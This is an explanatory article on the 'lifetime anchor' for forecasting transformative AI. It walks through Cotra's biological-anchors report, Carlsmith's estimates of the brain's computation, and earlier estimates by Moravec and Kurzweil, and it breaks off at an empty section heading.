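# The lifetime anchor: estimating the compute needed to train human-level AI from a human brain's lifetime of computation

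## What the lifetime anchor is

The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that training a transformative artificial intelligence takes about as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, adjusted for how much better or worse the machine's methods are than the brain's. The usual estimate of the brain's total is about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Ajeya Cotra (2020) set out the hypothesis under this name in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, while working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Her report used six "biological anchors", biological quantities used as starting points for a forecast, and gave the lifetime anchor a probability of 5%. Steven Byrnes (2021) argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* that 10^24 could be far too high if researchers one day work out the brain's learning algorithm.

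Transformative AI, or TAI, means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists earlier definitions, including a version of this one that Holden Karnofsky used in 2016 and others with different thresholds, such as AI that replaces people in half or more of economically useful work. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 conversation with Daniel Filan, Cotra tied the term to growth, describing AI that makes the economy double every two and a half years instead of the current 25 or so. Transformative AI differs slightly from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do everything a human can do, and do it as well, because a transformative system might outdo people at some kinds of work and have gaps in others. To have something definite to estimate, Cotra asks about a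 single trained model that would cause such growth if copies of it were working everywhere.

### Operations, training and running

Computers represent most of the numbers in an AI system as floating-point numbers, which are written as significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power, as in scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. An amount of computation is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The V100, a chip for AI work, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

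Estimates in this field differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and three are a factor of 1,000. Cotra told Filan that her own range for the compute needed to train a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude, so a factor of two matters little.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the network on many examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters. This takes far more computation than using the trained network once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The lifetime anchor estimates training compute, which is the total FLOP used in training.

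Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had concentrated on when a computer as fast as the brain would become cheap. That mainly concerns running a human-level AI rather than training one, and such a computer is of little use without the brain's program. These forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that they came out too early because they underestimated what it would take to find that program. The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed to find it by treating a human childhood as the brain's training run.

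### The calculation

Cotra multiplies the brain's speed by the time it spends learning:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The speed is Carlsmith's central estimate. It is based on the brain having 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), with each synapse passing on a signal about once a second and each signal counting for one to ten FLOP. For the time, Cotra assumes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. Counting from conception would add about 2%.

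On this estimate, ten V100s match the brain's speed, so they would need the full 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A thousand running nonstop would take just under four months. Byrnes reports that Cotra put the 2019 price of that much computation at about $10 million. By then, AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that learned to play the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knows either input exactly. Carlsmith finds speeds from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and one could as well end the brain's training at 18 as at 32:

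| Brain's speed | 18 years of learning (5.7 × 10^8 seconds) | 32 years of learning (10^9 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

Counting only the years to age 18 lowers the total by 43%, about a quarter of an order of magnitude. The brain's assumed speed matters much more. A lifetime comes to a tenth of the compute AlphaStar used at the bottom of the range, and forty times what Google's language model PaLM used at the top. The PaLM figure, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is from the research group Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Cotra's report. Carlsmith also gives a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s, in which case a lifetime would exceed 10^30 FLOP.

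Carlsmith estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software and enough memory and bandwidth. These figures do not count operations in the brain itself, and neurons need not do anything resembling floating-point arithmetic. So 10^24 FLOP would probably be enough to run a program as capable as the brain for 32 years, though a more efficient program might need less.

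### Why compare a training run with growing up

The brain is the only known general intelligence that came about by learning, and Epoch AI describes its role in Cotra's framework as a "proof of concept". A newborn cannot speak, count or plan a journey. Some decades later the same brain can hold down a job, and it learned much of what it needs for that from experience. At least one learning procedure can therefore get from an infant's abilities to an adult's within a single life, using about 10^24 FLOP. Engineers with an equally efficient procedure would need a similar amount of compute, but the example of the brain doesn't show whether they have one or could find one soon.

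Compute is convenient to estimate partly because it has a unit. Data and algorithms have no standard measure, as Epoch AI points out, and many of the algorithms that succeeded in deep learning had existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them competitive. But an estimate of compute alone doesn't give a date for TAI. Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised models might change the economy before any single model could, and that data or training environments might delay TAI even after the compute became affordable.

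The hypothesis depends on how much the brain computes, whether learning within a lifetime is the right counterpart to training, and how the machine's efficiency compares with the brain's.

Whether we count the computation of a lifetime or of evolution affects the estimate far more than the brain's speed does. Babies may be born with a good deal already in place. Cotra mentions an intuitive grasp of faces, the structure of language, physics, and the edges between objects. Evolution may also have set the objectives that guide the brain's learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Byrnes's picture of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns from experience during the animal's life and one that steers. The article also suggests that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that a learner tries to reduce) to train different parts of the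 cortex.

If all this inheritance counts as training, the estimate must also include the computation done by the brains of our ancestors and of every animal that lived alongside them. Cotra roughly estimates this total at 10^41 FLOP, by multiplying the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by the about 10^25 FLOP/s performed by all the animals alive at a given moment. That is 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure. One can defend leaving it out on the ground that evolution produced an architecture and a learning rule. In AI, researchers design these, and they don't have to repeat half a billion years of evolution to do it.

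The size of the genome gives this defence some support. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, and the brain has more than 100,000 synapses for every byte of it, so evolution cannot have written an adult's knowledge into the genome connection by connection. An excellent learning algorithm would fit in 750 megabytes, however, and it may take a lot of compute to find.

Comparing efficiency takes one more unit, because a machine need not learn at a human pace. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would have in one second, however fast the machine runs. People read three or four words a second, so three or four words make up one subjective second for a language model, even if it gets through thousands of them in that time. Training compute then splits in two:

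training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds of experience)

The brain is estimated to perform 10^15 FLOP per second over a lifetime of 10^9 seconds, for a total of 10^24 FLOP. A machine that did ten times the brain's work per subjective second and needed a hundred lifetimes of experience would use 1,000 times that total. This multiple is called the inefficiency factor. The hundred lifetimes reflect poor sample efficiency, meaning that the machine needs more data than a person to reach the same level of skill. Cotra's median for the factor is about 1,000, which raises the estimate to 10^27 FLOP. Byrnes argues for a value well below 1.

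The lifetime anchor takes its amount of experience from human life and assumes nothing about the size of the model. The anchors on which Cotra put most weight instead start from a model of a certain size and calculate how much experience it needs. That amount depends heavily on the horizon length, which is how much subjective time must pass before a learner finds out whether what it did was good. The horizon length may be a second for guessing the next word of a text, but it could be years for learning to do scientific research.

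### Two claims that share a number

Cotra and Byrnes both start from 10^24 FLOP, but their final estimates differ by more than a factor of 1,000, mainly because they have different machines in mind.

Cotra's claim is about deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which today's leading AI systems are built on. She asks how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out a design. The date matters because of algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Her main evidence of this progress, which the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints, was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. By 2019, matching AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, took about 44 times less compute than AlexNet itself had needed,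 a halving roughly every 16 months.

A training run's effective compute is its physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since some base year. The retrospective uses Epoch AI's figures for frontier models, in which physical compute grows 3.6 times a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0 times, so effective compute grows about 10.7 times. If algorithmic gains like these carried over to a transformative model, they would offset an inefficiency factor of 1,000 in about 13 years at the AlexNet rate and in a little over six at the frontier rate. Cotra expected slower progress than the AlexNet figures suggest, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a model that nobody has trained.

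Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI, meaning general AI that uses learning and inference algorithms similar in kind to the human brain's, without copying a particular brain. He supposes that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, that the algorithm is simple enough for people to understand, and that they will eventually work it out. If so, he thinks training a model to the level of TAI could plausibly cost less than $10 million. The world would then have a hardware overhang, with far more computing power available than the new algorithm needs, so developers could scale it up at once. He acknowledges that he gives no evidence for these suppositions in that essay.

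The same observation can therefore count against Cotra's claim without affecting Byrnes's. If a deep-learning run of 10^25 FLOP fails to transform the economy, that is evidence against the low end of the lifetime anchor for that year's algorithms. It has no bearing on how much compute a brain-like algorithm would need, since nobody has had one to run yet. Success with deep learning at 10^27 FLOP would not show that brain-like learning needs little compute, either. The two claims are still related, because Cotra allowed for both steady algorithmic improvement and breakthroughs that make an impossible training task feasible. Discovering the brain's algorithm would be one of those breakthroughs, and a trend line through six image classifiers can't predict when it would happen.

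## 1988 to 2020: How many operations per second the brain performs

The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain's speed comes from a line of estimates that began in the early 1970s. Hans Moravec was then writing vision programs for a mainframe that ran them very slowly. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were too slow. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second, while the computers available to AI researchers at the time performed about 10^6.

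### Moravec's retina

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wanted a part of the nervous system that did something computers could already do. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement in the image as well as catching light. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, each covering its own patch of the image, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, therefore calculated:

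100 instructions × 1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec then scaled this up to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain's 1,500 cubic centimetres are about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14. Carlsmith attributes the 10^14 figure to the 1988 book, but Moravec's *The Universal Robot* cites that book for 10^13.

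The weak step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Going from 10^9 to 10^13 operations per second means multiplying by 10,000, but the neuron counts in the 1998 paper (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) give a factor of only 1,000. Depending on what one counts, the same method gives anywhere from 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal match was consistent with the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a guess of a third or a three-hundredth would have fitted an estimate ten times lower or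 higher equally well.

Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not simulations of individual neurons. Dividing 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which he considered probably too few to simulate a cell that can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second.

Later writers give earlier dates for Moravec's forecasts than his own texts do. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a fictional Moravec presents *Mind Children* as projecting strong AI for about 2010. The book gives that year as a date for hardware. It projects that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the target as a $10,000 computer by about 2020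 or 2030.) He also didn't expect anyone to use the expensive machines for human-level AI. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to make one artificial person when there were millions of real people.

In 1998, Moravec predicted that the necessary hardware would become cheap in the 2020s, and in 2004 he expected a $1,000 machine to perform 10^14 operations per second by about 2030. His dates for the robots themselves were later. In *The Universal Robot*, he predicted reasoning machines with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and machines that could replace people in every essential task from 2050. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots running at 10^14 instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

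### Counting synapses, and choosing a level of detail

Most other early estimates multiplied the number of synapses by the rate at which signals cross them, rather than using the retina. Carlsmith collected about a dozen, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use, so a flaw in the method would make all of them wrong.

Ray Kurzweil's estimates are among the best known. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16 per second. His 2005 book gives estimates that span five orders of magnitude. The highest, 10^19, is an upper bound for a simulation that preserves someone's personality. It allows 1,000 calculations for every signal crossing a synapse, to cover what happens in the neuron's branches. He also used Moravec's method to make two estimates in the book. One scales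 up from software that locates sounds and gives 10^14. The other scales up from a simulated piece of cerebellum, in which 10^4 neurons needed 10^8 calculations per second, and gives 10^15 for the whole brain.

In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed at each level of biological detail. Treating populations of neurons as an analogue network takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and simulating individual neurons and their spikes takes 10^18. Including the cell's metabolism raises this to 10^25, and following the random behaviour of single molecules takes 10^43. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most attendees seemed to place the necessary detail between spiking neurons and metabolism, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Carlsmith suspects that the choice of attendees strongly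 affected the result.

### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 report and tried four methods. He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail for the model to perform the brain's tasks. The hard part is deciding how much detail is enough. His rule is that the model can leave out any process inside a cell that doesn't change the signals the cell sends to other cells.

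Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical impulses. A spike travels along the neuron's axon to its synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires in turn. Carlsmith budgets for the synapses like this:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

The usual count of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses comes from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

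Carlsmith differs most from earlier writers on the firing rate, which several of them assumed was around 100 spikes a second. Spikes use energy, and Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more than the whole brain normally consumes. An average of 13 would use more than the entire body does. Lennie estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Electrode recordings suggest higher rates, but they may favour active cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second.

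The last factor is the number of FLOPs per spike. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength, or weight, to the next neuron's voltage. This addition takes one FLOP, which is the low end of the budget, and eight bits of precision would probably be enough. The high end is 100 FLOPs, to allow for more complex models. Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, estimated 40 by including how a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds.

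| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| Middle of each range, in orders of magnitude | 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | 10^15 |
| High | 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

An average of 10 spikes per second would raise the high end to 10^18, but then Lennie's energy figures would have to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

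### Deciding when a neuron fires

The model must also work out when each neuron fires. This looks cheap, since there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. But a simulation that checks each neuron every millisecond does so 1,000 times a second, and the neuron itself fires once a second at most. The extra checking cancels the saving. What it costs depends on the neuron model:

| Model | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
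|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, the simple unit common in deep learning | 1 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking neuron | 13 | 1,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which tracks currents of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 10,000 | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one detailed neuron | 10^7 | 1,000 | 10^21 |

Carlsmith takes the Izhikevich model as a reasonable default and thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is more than the task requires. Simple models have had some success at predicting real neurons. In one experiment on the retina, the correlation between a model's output and a cell's response to a film was about 80%, compared with 85 to 90% between the cell's own responses to repeated showings. But many such results come from the retina or from tissue in a dish. In most of the brain, nobody knows what a given neuron contributes, so it is hard to say how accurate a model's predictions have to be.

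The last row of the table comes from work on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can combine their inputs nonlinearly and even produce their own spikes, but the simplest models treat them as wires leading to the cell body. One study of living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that this needn't cost much. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear operation. If the cell body adds everything up and applies one nonlinear operation, the cost is 1,010 FLOP. Now suppose that ten dendritic branches each handle 100 inputs and pass their results to the cell body. The cost rises only to 1,120:

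10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120

Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more nonlinear operations than inputs, so with these estimates of the compute per operation, the increase can't exceed about elevenfold. However, Carlsmith points out that this argument starts from a model that processes every input at every time step, whereas his estimate for synapses counts only spikes. Recalculating 100 or 1,000 branches every millisecond could multiply that estimate by 100 or 1,000.

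Beniaguev and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2020 that reproducing a neuron's behavior takes a lot of computation. They trained a neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. That network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all the neurons in a brain. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

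Carlsmith treats this result as only suggestive. It was new and unpublished, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might be enough. They also required very precise predictions of both voltage and spike times, which the brain may not need. A system can also be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. Carlsmith still considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing requires.

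### Learning and slower signals

A model of the brain with fixed synapses could not learn new tasks, so an estimate that covers a childhood of learning must include the compute needed to change the synapses. Carlsmith includes it because he counts learning a new task as one of the brain's tasks.

No one knows what learning rule the brain uses, so he looked at how much compute several candidates would need. In the simplest, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run the same network without learning. A model by Benna and Fusi, which gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Even at 30, a starting figure of 10^15 would rise only to 3 ×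 10^16.

Some learning rules would require more computation than this estimate allows. Second-order methods, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, require a great deal of computation in large networks. But none of the experts proposed a way for the brain to carry out such a method, and Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, thought it very implausible that it does. Konrad Kording raised the possibility that the brain also adjusts its ion channels, which are far more numerous than its synapses.

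The brain's energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning could add. According to Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the neocortex's energy. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the estimate for signalling alone. That assumption is very uncertain, but it would be odd if most of the brain's computation used less than half of its energy.

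The brain also signals in other ways. Neurons release peptides and gases that drift through the surrounding tissue, and some neurons connect through direct electrical junctions. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and may also take part. Carlsmith doubts that these add much to the total because, compared with spikes, each is slower, less precise in where it acts, no more common, or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks. He doesn't argue that they are unimportant.

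### Synapses at rest

At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a synapse is idle nearly all the time, and the mechanistic estimate counts no FLOPs for the milliseconds when it is idle. Carlsmith calls this the sparse FLOPs assumption. Many people who simulate brains instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at one FLOP per update, the lowest total equals the top of his range. Over a 32-year lifetime, that would come to between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP.

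Ordinary neural-network software also wastes operations on silent units, because it represents each one as a zero and usually multiplies by it anyway. In a white paper that Carlsmith cites, the chipmaker Cerebras criticized this waste and noted that half to nearly all of the numbers in a deep-learning calculation can be zero. A graphics chip reaches its rated speed on large, regular blocks of multiplication and gains little from skipping zeros scattered among them.

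Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, not a reason to think the brain performs more computation. Some simulators already avoid it. In a large 2009 simulation, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived.

His count seems right for the operations a program must perform, but it may understate how many chips are needed to run it. Ten V100s have a theoretical peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, but they could fall well short of that rate when running a program whose activity is as sparse as the brain's. A network designed for such chips would avoid this loss by keeping more of its units active, as long as it could still do the same tasks.

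### Three other routes to a number

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also describes Moravec's functional method, which finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can do and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate for the retina is probably too low, because the retina not only detects edges and motion but also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light, and signals when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one scales by neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy, so the total is between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

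These high figures and the one from Beniaguev and colleagues share a weakness. Both come from deep networks that researchers fitted to the behaviour of cells, and the amount of computation such a network needs depends partly on how they built it.

The visual cortex gives lower numbers. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, which makes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith supposes, for a middle estimate, that matching human recognition fully would take 100 times as much and that this work occupies 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the classifier's share of the brain is 0.01 to 0.1%:

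10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

10^12 FLOP/s ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s

Other assumptions widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. He calls the two assumed values "very made-up", so the agreement with the mechanistic range is weak support at best.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The ceiling would be about 10^21 FLOP/s if every FLOP erased eight bits, or about 10^19 if each erased as many bits as a multiplication does on present-day chips. These ceilings would be firm if the brain worked by erasing bits as a chip does, but in theory a computer can do a great deal while erasing very few. Various experts were still quite confident that the brain's tasks need far fewer FLOP/s than the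 ceiling allows. Carlsmith found their arguments about the energy the brain's hardware dissipates stronger than their arguments about its algorithm.

The communication method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, used traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a supercomputer searches a network of connected points. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

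That ratio reflects how engineers designed eight machines, and the ratio in an evolved brain may be different. Christiano made a looser comparison and found the brain's capacity for communication no better than a single V100 GPU's, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

### How sure Carlsmith was

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. His median estimate for running one particular kind of brain model is about the same. He found the reasons for going below the range of 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than those for going above it. The reasons for going below include that neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be wasteful, and that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

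It is also easier to show that a compute budget is sufficient than to show that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only existing bridge, which gives a number that is enough to build a bridge but doesn't show whether fewer would work.

His estimate of a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks need more than 10^21 FLOP/s is a personal judgement, informed partly by interviews. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates, though some favoured higher ones. Neuroscientists could not yet settle the matter even for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They had mapped its 302 neurons by 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

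Memory may be a tighter constraint than speed. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program had to rebuild the brain's anatomy at every time step.

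## 2020: Cotra's lifetime anchor and why she gave it a 5% probability

In July 2020 Cotra circulated a draft report that used Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s to make a forecast. The least computation that would train a transformative model with 2020 methods was unknown, so in Part 3 of the report she wrote down six hypotheses about it, gave each a probability distribution and a weight, and combined the distributions. The lifetime anchor is the hypothesis that requires the least computation, and she gave it the smallest weight.

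### The six hypotheses

| Hypothesis | What sets the training compute | Median for 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^27 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome anchor | A model with one parameter for each byte of the human genome, and feedback after a year or more | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
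| Neural network, medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized model that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A roughly brain-sized model that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | | 10% |

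A hypothesis's weight is the probability that it comes close to the true minimum, which is different from the probability that its compute would be enough. Cotra was about 90% confident that the evolution anchor's compute or less would be enough, but she gave that anchor only 10% because she expected much of that compute to be unnecessary. By her count, the AlphaStar run used less computation than all the world's animal brains perform in one second. If machine learning were as inefficient as evolution, that much computation should have produced only the abilities of a tiny jellyfish.

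Nearly two thirds of the weight goes to the neural-network hypotheses. For these, Cotra imagined a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain's rate, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, in the same range as the brain's synapses. The factor of ten is a compromise. She told Filan that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones, but that a transformative model could do without some of the brain's abilities, which saves about one. Training such a model then takes:

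training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per data point) × (data points)

The number of data points comes from a scaling law, an empirical curve that relates a model's size to the amount of data needed to train it. In Cotra's central version, that number grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. The horizon length is the number of subjective seconds per data point, and it accounts for most of the difference between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP. In her examples to Filan, a data point could be a single predicted word, a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour's work on a maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book.

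Cotra treated the long-horizon version as a cautious default and gave an 80% probability that training would take the compute it estimates or less. A lower estimate requires dropping at least one of its assumptions, such as that a transformative model must practise long tasks from start to finish. The lifetime anchor drops the most, since it uses neither the model's size nor the scaling law.

### Why she multiplied by a thousand

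Cotra doubted that a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP was the right starting point, but she first considered how much compute training would require if it were. She had already allowed a factor of ten for the inefficiency of human designs when estimating how many FLOP per second the model would need to run. She thought the allowance for training should be larger, mainly because existing models used so much data.

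OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading at normal speed would need about 100 billion seconds to read them, or a hundred of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, practiced for 7,000 subjective years, or about 200 lifetimes. AlphaStar practiced StarCraft for 400,000 years, or more than 10,000 lifetimes, whereas professional players of such games train for a few years. None of these systems was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect a transformative one to need much less data.

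These ratios compare amounts of experience, so they don't carry over directly to compute. AlphaStar used 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of a brain's lifetime total. Spread over about 10^13 subjective seconds of play, that is about 10^10 FLOP per second, a hundred-thousandth of the brain's rate. AlphaStar was therefore a much smaller learner than a brain, and its example alone doesn't show how much experience a brain-sized learner would need.

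The scaling law gave Cotra another reason for a bigger allowance, because it suggests that a larger learner would need more experience. A model that uses ten times as much compute per second usually has about ten times as many parameters, so it needs about six times (10^0.8) as many data points and about 63 times as much compute to train. If a poor architecture means a model needs ten times as much compute to run, the training estimate should therefore rise by nearly two orders of magnitude.

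Cotra also drew on comparisons between other human technologies and their natural counterparts. Paul Christiano had looked briefly at several such pairs and found that the human versions tend to be worse by one to three orders of magnitude in energy use, and by three to five in manufacturing cost. Cotra told Filan that solar panels, for example, turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but are far more expensive to make. She thought of the brain's FLOP/s as something like a running cost and the FLOP of a whole childhood as something like a manufacturing cost, so she expected the larger gap for the childhood figure. The analogy is loose, because each solar panel has to be manufactured separately, while a developer can train a model once and then copy it for almost nothing.

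The last allowance is for what babies inherit. Cotra expected that giving a model the same head start would take some extra compute, even if it were easy for engineers to do. Researchers might need trial and error to build the right expectations into the model, or the model might have to spend the beginning of its training reaching the level of a newborn.

Cotra settled on a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", which moves the median to 10^27 FLOP. The data comparisons suggest a gap of two to four orders of magnitude, model size suggests about two, and the manufacturing comparison suggests three to five. These are mostly estimates of the same gap, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. Three orders of magnitude is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but two or four would also have been reasonable.

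### A spread of five orders of magnitude

The full distribution is the product of Cotra's distribution for the brain's speed, 10^9 seconds, and a distribution for the inefficiency factor. The inefficiency factor has a skewed log-normal distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail when plotted in orders of magnitude. Its median is 1,000 and its standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude. Cotra thus gave even odds that a thousand lifetimes of brain compute would be enough, and if they were not, the requirement could be enormously higher.

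She based this width on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. She explained to Filan, when discussing model size, that someone in 1960 could have done much the same calculation from the brain and reached much the same central estimate, although the algorithms of 1960 were far worse than those of 2020. She tried to correct for this by comparing today's human technologies with nature, and by making the distribution wide enough that shifting it by ten years' worth of algorithmic progress in either direction would change little.

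The problem is especially clear for the lifetime anchor. The 10^24 FLOP figure estimates a human brain's computation, so no discovery in computer science will change it. The inefficiency factor has to account for everything that depends on the year, and it is also the input with the least evidence.

### Too little experience for so large a model

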